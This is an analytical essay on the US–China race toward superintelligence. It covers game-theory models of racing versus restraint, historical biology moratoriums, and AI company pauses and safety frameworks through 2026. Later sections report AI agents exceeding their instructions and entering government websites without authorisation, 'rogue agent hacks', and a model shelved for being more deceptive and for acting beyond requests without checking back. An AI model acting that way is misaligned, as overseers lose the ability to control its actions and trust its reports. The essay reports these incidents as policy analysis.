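- The **capability gap**, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. It is 0 for equal rivals.
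- The **winner's advantage**, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The **cost of lost control**, C, uses the same scale. If the winner loses control of its ASI, both states get −C.
- **Uncertainty**, σ, determines how much luck affects the result. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed helps.
- The **safety level**, s, is 1 for a state that adopts the moratorium and 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15% chance of losing control if it wins.

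If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the states are equal. A state that races while its rival holds back raises its chance of winning from P to P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), where the boost B is (1 − s)/σ. When σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races against an equal rival that holds back wins 82% of the time.

State i, facing state j, can then expect a payoff of

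P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

The first bracket is the value of winning, which depends on the state's own precautions, and the second is the value of losing, which depends on its rival's precautions.

For equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each side's payoffs depend on the cost of lost control as follows:

| C | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Kind of game |
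|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Trust game |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Holding back is always better |

The game changes at two thresholds. The frontrunner holds back if its rival does once

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it holds back even against a racing rival once

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

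For the laggard, P replaces 1 − P. Equal rivals have the same thresholds, and in this case they are about 1.6 and 8.9.

The threshold for holding back alone is much higher because doing so does little to prevent disaster. A state that holds back alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%. Its reckless rival then usually wins, so the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%.

Few people could say whether they think C is above 1.6, but W and C affect the thresholds only through the ratio W/(1 + C). This ratio is how bad losing the race would be compared with a disaster, with both measured relative to winning. Equal rivals can agree to hold back if losing would be less than 39% as bad as a disaster. Each would hold back alone only if losing would be less than 10% as bad. A government that thought domination by its rival was half as bad as human extinction would race.

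Between the two thresholds, the trust each side needs falls quickly as C rises. At C = 2, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do the same, while at C = 5 a 20% chance is enough.

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

| World | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both states race |
| Trust | Both race, or both hold back |
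| Subversion | The frontrunner holds back and the laggard races |
| Safe Harmony | Both hold back |

Subversion requires a clear leader, so it never occurs between equal rivals. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so that the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. With the other figures unchanged, both race if C is below about 1.4 and both hold back if it is above about 3.6. Between those values, the states are in Subversion. The frontrunner is likely enough to win that it holds back, while the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Trust cannot occur at this gap, because once C is above about 1.4 the frontrunner holds back whatever the laggard does.

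### If a halt meant that nobody built ASI

In this model's "moratorium", both states hold back, but someone still builds ASI, because the chances of winning and losing always add up to 1. Roussel and colleagues therefore show when rivals would both choose to build ASI carefully, not when they would stop. They also assume that a state that holds back can make its ASI completely safe, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

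*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a true halt, in which neither side builds ASI, nothing changes, and both get 0. A side whose rival has stopped therefore faces the lone developer's choice described earlier. It does best to keep to the halt if the chance of disaster is above G/(G + D), where G is the gain from winning and D is the loss from a disaster. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a halt is stable once the risk is above 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The paper is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, whose claim that deterrence would fail unless the risk was well above 50% is correct only if a disaster would be no worse than winning would be good.

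Ash's main fear was that a rival would build ASI in secret and win. The formula does not include how bad it is to lose, so this fear cannot turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does raise the amount of trust each side needs. Suppose the risk is 15%, a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and losing is as bad as winning is good. A state should then stop only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival has stopped. If losing is twice as bad, the state needs to be at least 72% sure.

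True halts are also harder to sustain than careful development. A state that stops while its rival builds ASI is certain to lose, so in the post's model, stopping alone is never worthwhile unless disaster is also certain. Suppose a world without ASI is worth 0.5 on Roussel and colleagues' scale, halfway between winning and losing. Equal rivals with a 15% risk could keep a true halt only if C was above 2.3, compared with 1.6 for the moratorium.

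The 15% risk is another assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers, whose answers vary enormously. In their model, the same number also determines how much speed a state gains by racing, although a dangerous shortcut may not save much time. The table shows what happens to equal rivals when one figure at a time differs from the first row:

| Case | Holds back if the rival does | Holds back even if the rival races |
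|---|---|---|
| W = 1, 15% risk, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage, W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A higher risk makes an agreement easier but makes it much harder for a state to hold back alone, because a state that accepts a 30% risk gains enough speed to beat an otherwise equal but careful rival 95% of the time. If recklessness saves less time than this, the last row is less reliable.

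Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, and conclude that this uncertainty favours restraint. In their formulas, though, a larger σ only makes the winner harder to predict. When σ doubles, a state that races while an equally matched rival holds back wins 68% of the time instead of 82%, so it has less reason to cut corners. Doubts about whether anyone can build ASI might also favour restraint, but this model does not test that.

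### Rivals who can respond

In the models so far, each side chooses once, but real governments can watch each other and change course. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares both situations. In its model, exactly one of two countries will build AGI. The country that builds it gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to a steady pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x of building AGI first, where x is less than half.

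If a country accelerates while its rival holds steady, it makes an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than c, and in a trust game if it is smaller. For example, if coming first is worth 100 more than coming second, x is 20% and c is 10, the gain is 30 and both countries accelerate.

In this model, a country won't hold back alone, however great the harm from acceleration, because its rival's acceleration would do the full harm to both countries anyway. Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they assume that one state's caution makes a disaster somewhat less likely. Which assumption is better depends on whether the careful side still has a real chance of finishing first.

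Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The two could agree to keep a steady pace and to both accelerate permanently if either cheats. Suppose ordinary AI earns them the same amount whatever they do. In the example, a country that cheats gains 30 only if AGI arrives before the other side responds, but it always loses 10 from the extra danger. So neither country gains by cheating as long as AGI has less than a one-in-three chance of arriving in any given round. Countries that would both accelerate in a single choice can therefore cooperate if they can respond in time. Faster detection makes this easier, since AGI is less likely to arrive in a round of one month than in a round of a year. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) finds that risks that build up over time could create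 conditions for cooperation too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop their AI development at any moment. They say their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a share of the fastest possible pace of AI development. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, can happen only while the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research. Racing increases a company's own profits at a rate α and reduces its rival's at a rate β.

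Suppose the yearly danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If that danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace, because each would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and an all-out race is not. Between these two cut-offs, either can happen.

Suppose racing raises a company's own profits at 40% a year and cuts its rival's at 30%, and safety research advances at half of AI's top speed. If the danger is then between 5% and 20% a year, both companies would be better off if they both slowed down, but a company that slows down against a determined racer just gives up its lead. If safety research advanced at 80% of AI's top speed, this range would fall to between 2% and 8%. Faster safety research would therefore give even selfish companies more reason to slow down, because they would have less growth to give up.

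Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that develops models privately can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. In the example, if the danger is 6% a year, the companies can keep to a safe pace only if each learns of the other's progress within about eleven months. If the danger is 10% a year, they can tolerate a delay of about four and a half years.

This result is compatible with what Armstrong and colleagues found, though it looks like the opposite. In their model, teams choose once and cannot respond, so a leader can use knowledge of its rivals only to judge how closely they are following. When rivals can respond, they can also use what they know to catch cheating. An agreement would therefore benefit most from evidence of whether each side is complying, although inspectors could hardly collect it without learning something about how advanced each side is.

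### How much the winner would gain

The case for racing depends on the winner gaining a large advantage. Its supporters often expect a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead great enough to dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but argue that it implies three dangers. A government that expected its rival's ASI to end its independence would have a reason to attack the data centres before the ASI was finished. An ASI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

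If Katzke and Futerman are right, W and C rise together, and people who exaggerate the prize also strengthen the case for avoiding the race. But the race becomes a trust game only if the danger grows enough to outweigh the temptation. They give reasons to expect this but measure neither the danger nor the temptation, and in one of their own examples the danger is too small. America expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If America fears Chinese domination and loss of control equally, it will build. It would prefer to stop only if an agreement lowered the chance that China builds to below 10%.

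Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner's advantage would be so large. A country with today's AI might be helpless against one with vastly better systems, but a rival only one or two generations behind might not be. They say that AI companies' security is generally at level two or three on a five-level scale, and that a company would need to be near the top to keep out a determined state. China and America could therefore steal each other's models. A country falling behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even against an opponent with ASI.

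The main objection is that recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could steal or sabotage the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the AI harder to control, and a country cannot dominate the world with an ASI it does not control. This is a good reason to doubt that winning would be safe, but it does little to reassure a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control.

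Amodei thinks America usually leads China by at most about six to twelve months. At the rates given earlier, a lead of that length means having roughly 3 to 11 times as much effective compute. Nobody knows whether such a gap between two very advanced systems would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. History is weak evidence that it would not, since armies have usually needed years to turn a new general-purpose technology into large numbers of better weapons.

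After allowing for the dangers of racing and a smaller prize, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but this is only barely true. America does equally well by racing or holding back if China holds back, and does better by racing if China races, so any doubt that China will hold back favours racing. If the payoff for racing alone were 2 instead of 3, America should hold back whenever it thought China at least 50% likely to do so. They also argue that America should not treat China's choice as fixed, because China would be more likely to race if America did.

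The winner's advantage depends partly on policy. If each side credibly promised to share the benefits of ASI, losing would be less frightening. In the main worked case, raising the value of a safe loss from zero to 30% of the value of a victory halves the level of harm from losing control at which equal rivals can agree to hold back.

### What American and Chinese leaders seem to believe

Governments act on their own estimates of these quantities, and one sceptical government is enough to cause a race. Suppose the two states are equal and the figures are those of the main worked case, except that one leader thinks C is 1 and the other thinks it is 5. The first will race whatever the other does, so the second will race in response, even though it would have joined a mutual pause.

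In September 2026, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America was ahead of China and would stay there, according to Rendall and colleagues. His administration's July 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. These statements suggest that American leaders believe the winner would gain a large advantage. They are much weaker evidence of how bad those leaders think losing control of AI would be, and slogans are a poor guide to what a government would accept in private talks.

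Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who in 2025 found no support in public statements or investment for the idea that China is racing to AGI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in a recent speech, but admits that it is hard for an outsider to know what to make of this.

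Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than this suggests. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop ASI, with more than $53 billion of investment. A government that is not racing now could also decide to back such a company later. And the academic judgements are not fully independent, since Dung co-wrote both papers.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control. They point to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI, and to the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These events show that officials took the subject seriously, but they happened before Trump returned to office. Founding an institute to test models is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

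If China is holding back, what America should do depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a trust game, America would lose by racing and would give China a reason to race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, America could win by racing while China holds back.

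## Whether restraint has held in practice

Models of a race depend on payoffs that nobody can measure, so it helps to look at what people did when they could have built something dangerous. Biologists have faced that choice several times since the 1970s and have often held back, which refutes the claim that people build whatever they can. It is harder to test whether people always build what is valuable, because the answer depends on how much the biologists gave up by stopping.

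### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned that the bacteria might spread, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments of this kind, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

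About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but still wanted to rule out a few experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules for the laboratories it funded.

No laboratory is known to have broken the pause. The field was small, most of its leaders knew one another, and anyone who ran a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it to get credit. Researchers also gave up only months of work, which they expected to resume.

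The rules came under more strain once researchers were close to a valuable product. In 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing others to clone the insulin gene and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the results, and the journal Science reported the breach within months. A year later, the start-up Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria.

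Asilomar is a better precedent for pacing ASI research than for stopping it, though people who want to stop it sometimes cite the conference. The scientists wanted to continue their recombinant DNA research, paused briefly to agree on precautions, and went on to found the biotechnology industry.

### Cloned and edited children

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans, and dozens of countries later made human cloning a crime. In 2002, a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no evidence. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has shown that a cloned person exists, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

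Restraint on human cloning has lasted the longest of any case on this list, and it has also required giving up the least. Infertile couples have other treatments, and cloned animals often die before or soon after birth. Armies and companies have little to gain, because a clone would take twenty years to grow up. A clinic could try in secret, but to prove that it had succeeded it would have to present the child, whose DNA would be evidence of the crime.

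Editing the genes of embryos offers parents more, since it might prevent inherited disease. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. He Jiankui had used a forged ethics approval, and several foreign scientists had known of his plans without reporting them. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

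One scientist with a small team therefore broke a norm that nearly all his colleagues supported, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The norm still survived, and nobody has confirmed another such birth. But commercial interest is returning. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive said it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos.

A norm against ASI might have to prevent every breach, unlike a norm against editing embryos, which can survive breaches because each one affects a few children.

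### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and bans developing or stockpiling such weapons. The United States gave up little, because its generals considered biological weapons unreliable and it already had nuclear ones.

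The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made civilian medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

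Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. If their superiors agreed, this was a trust game that failed because Moscow did not trust Washington. The United States had stopped but had no way to convince Moscow, which gained a head start in weapons the United States no longer had.

This case is the most worrying for AI because it involves two great powers and a military technology. A state kept a huge violation secret for most of two decades, even after an accident that killed dozens of its own citizens. But inspectors with the right to enter the plants would have been much more likely to expose it.

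### Dangerous viruses and mirror bacteria

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal.

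Officials could easily see what their own grants paid for, but the pause did not cover research funded privately or from abroad. The scientists did not choose the pause, and many objected that they needed the experiments to prepare for pandemics, much as some alignment researchers say they need more capable models.

The most recent case, mirror bacteria, is the closest parallel to calls for a halt to ASI. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and have few natural enemies. They asked researchers not to build one and funders not to pay for it. Some of them, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working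 towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

These scientists gave up their own project before it could do any harm. But they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to refrain from using a finished design. They also exempted individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting medicines and are the part companies want.

### How far AI differs

| Case | Profit given up | Who could do it | Military use | Could others see a breach? |
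|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Little at first | A few dozen laboratories | Some | Usually, through publication |
| Cloned babies | Very little | Some fertility and animal laboratories | None | Yes, after a birth |
| Edited babies | Some | Many laboratories | Little | Only after a birth |
| Biological weapons | None | Most industrial states | Some, but unreliable | No |
| Gain-of-function research | Little | Specialised laboratories | Some | Yes, in work the government funded |
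| Mirror bacteria | Little | Nobody yet | Little | Probably, while few laboratories can try |
| ASI | Enormous | A handful of companies, for now | Very high | Large data centres, but not new algorithms |

People mostly kept to these limits when they had little to lose by doing so. The Soviet Union, the clearest case of a party that thought it had a lot to lose, cheated. None of the biologists gave up business on the scale that AI companies would lose. The six cases are also a small sample, and a biased one, because people remember moratoriums better than proposals that everyone ignored.

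Restraint is easier in AI than in embryo editing in one respect, because very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, while thousands of laboratories can edit an embryo. That advantage will shrink as algorithms improve and old chips get cheaper.

In most cases where restraint held, people could also give up the dangerous part and keep the profitable one. Biologists made insulin without making bacteria resistant to more antibiotics, and fertility clinics make money without cloning people. A ban on ASI that left ordinary AI products alone would fit this pattern if developers could separate the two, but at present the training that makes a model better at programming also makes it better at AI research.

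### The letter of 2023

The first large test for AI came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to step in if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

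No leading developer agreed to the pause the letter called for. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, the same month, and it released a chatbot in November. Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing existing plans rather than complying with the letter. He criticised it for missing most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed.

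The letter gave nobody a reason to stop first. It didn't list companies that would stop if the others did, and it offered no way to check whether they had. Its failure shows that a public appeal is not enough to stop a race, but it doesn't rule out that something else could.

### Promises to stop

Some companies began to make promises of their own in 2023. In September, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In December, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

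Clauses like these are supposed to bind a company before it knows how tempting the next model will be, but the company itself designs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the policy.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework. It still promised to halt development of a model with critical abilities until it had defined adequate safeguards. But it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind also said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

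Anthropic went further in February 2026, when the third version of its policy dropped its promise to pause even if other developers continued. The new version separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic used a form of the replacement argument, reasoning that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

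Together, these changes made a company's promise about its own models depend on what its rivals do. That is a sensible policy in a trust game, but if every company adopts it, none has to stop first, and a single reckless release could give all the others an excuse to continue.

### What happened when OpenAI reached its own limit

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the level at which its framework called for a halt. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". It had restricted Astra to more secure systems and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some Astra training that met the new security standard continued.

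Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI also concluded its original framework was obsolete for models that can hack on their own and said it would revise it.

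OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its finding. In the meantime, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeats that the company will slow or stop any system it cannot safeguard, as its framework requires.

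The clause led OpenAI to delay work and pay for better security. But the company wrote the new standard while its engineers were working to meet it, with a major product waiting. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if the safeguards had taken a year.

The law does little to hold OpenAI to its promise. Since May 2026, the company has had a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its duties under rules such as the European Union's AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework still defines OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can therefore change the practices that go beyond the law when it likes.

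### The employees' letter and the calls to slow down

By then, people inside the companies were asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI, whereas the 2023 letter had come mostly from outsiders. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

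But the new letter asked for much less. Nobody who signed it promised to slow down, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival labs that same day for their talk of doom. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the company heads who had signed "could just stop."

Within weeks, two of the companies paused some of their training. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a British government security test. Each company stopped without waiting for the other, so Sinofsky had a point. But both stopped to repair a specific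 failure and then resumed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

In September, the heads of the companies spoke more plainly. Musk replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's 12 September essay, and Altman told his employees that OpenAI was considering a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Three leading rivals now agreed in public that the race was too fast. In the trust game described earlier, this should have made it easier for each to hold back, but none set a date or named a model that it would not train.

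### The model OpenAI did not release

Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions again, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It still launched two other models that week, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026).

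On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was better at persisting with a task without human help, but also more deceptive and more willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

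This is the best example so far of an AI company holding back a frontier model because of how the model behaved. No law required it, and OpenAI lost at least some weeks of sales. But the company's safety and commercial interests were largely aligned, since few businesses want to buy an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. Restraint would be tested harder if customers loved a model and only safety researchers distrusted it.

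The gap was also short. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the successor, on 17 November. Customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks for the next version, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have appeared.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The same people who judged GPT-6.1 unsafe decided what its successor had to achieve, and they could have decided differently under more pressure from rivals.

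There was plenty of such pressure. Google DeepMind released a model on 18 November, its fourth in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released new models in September and again by mid-November. Nothing suggests that either company delayed a release because OpenAI had cancelled one.

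### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, President Trump hosted industry leaders and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei described it as "a start".

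The Accord set no dates, so the administration and the companies agreed on some in December. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by that day, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

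A company could meet all of these deadlines without delaying any model. The Accord may still make later restraint easier, because an auditor already working inside a company could check whether it had kept a promise to pause. But the company would have to make that promise and let the auditor report to outsiders.

### Who has given up a lead

Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In the best-known example, Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won the consumer market. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

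That decision probably lost Anthropic a lot of business, although nobody can say how many of ChatGPT's customers it would have won. It also shows that one company's restraint may achieve little, since the race began a few months later anyway. Anthropic has still become one of the industry's leaders, which offers some reassurance to a company that fears a pause would ruin it.

The pauses of 2026 sacrificed less progress. At the earlier estimate of 11.25-fold growth a year, two weeks of progress adds about 10% to effective compute, and OpenAI paused only part of its work. However, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, a burden that will last as long as the monitoring does.

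Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Some of the longest interruptions were involuntary. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' findings, according to Fortune (2026). Customers returned afterward, and no rival had built a lead too large to overcome.

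No frontier developer has knowingly let a rival overtake it permanently in order to reduce the risk from ASI. Companies have accepted delays of weeks, and once of several months, when they could expect to catch up.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Slowing down together would address this problem, but antitrust law makes that legally risky.

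In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Judges condemn some agreements automatically, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by their effects on competition. A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to release no new models for six months, a court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to limit output. The companies might face heavy fines, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

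Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s, a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because the law does not let competitors defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. An AI company that defended a joint pause by saying the race was unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

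Governments have also taken legal action against companies for agreeing to hold back technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the major American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. The technology in both cases protected the public. AI developers could argue that they were holding back something dangerous, but they would have to persuade a court after they had taken the legal risk of agreeing.

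Competitors can usually share safety research, develop common tests and lobby the government together without much antitrust risk, so the employees' letter posed little legal danger. The Accord also does not limit what anyone may sell. If the companies later added a joint limit on training, the president's approval alone would not necessarily protect them. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or encouragement did not excuse an agreement that Congress had not authorised.

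Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor some voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims, though nobody has tested whether it could cover a pause in AI. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but that would not stop customers from suing. Nolan quotes a statement in which Anthropic asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, and it seems to have these problems in mind.

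An American antitrust exemption would not bind Chinese developers, or American ones that refused to join. Antitrust law helps explain why the companies have not paused together, but not why each company's own pauses have lasted only weeks.

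## Whether a halt could be enforced

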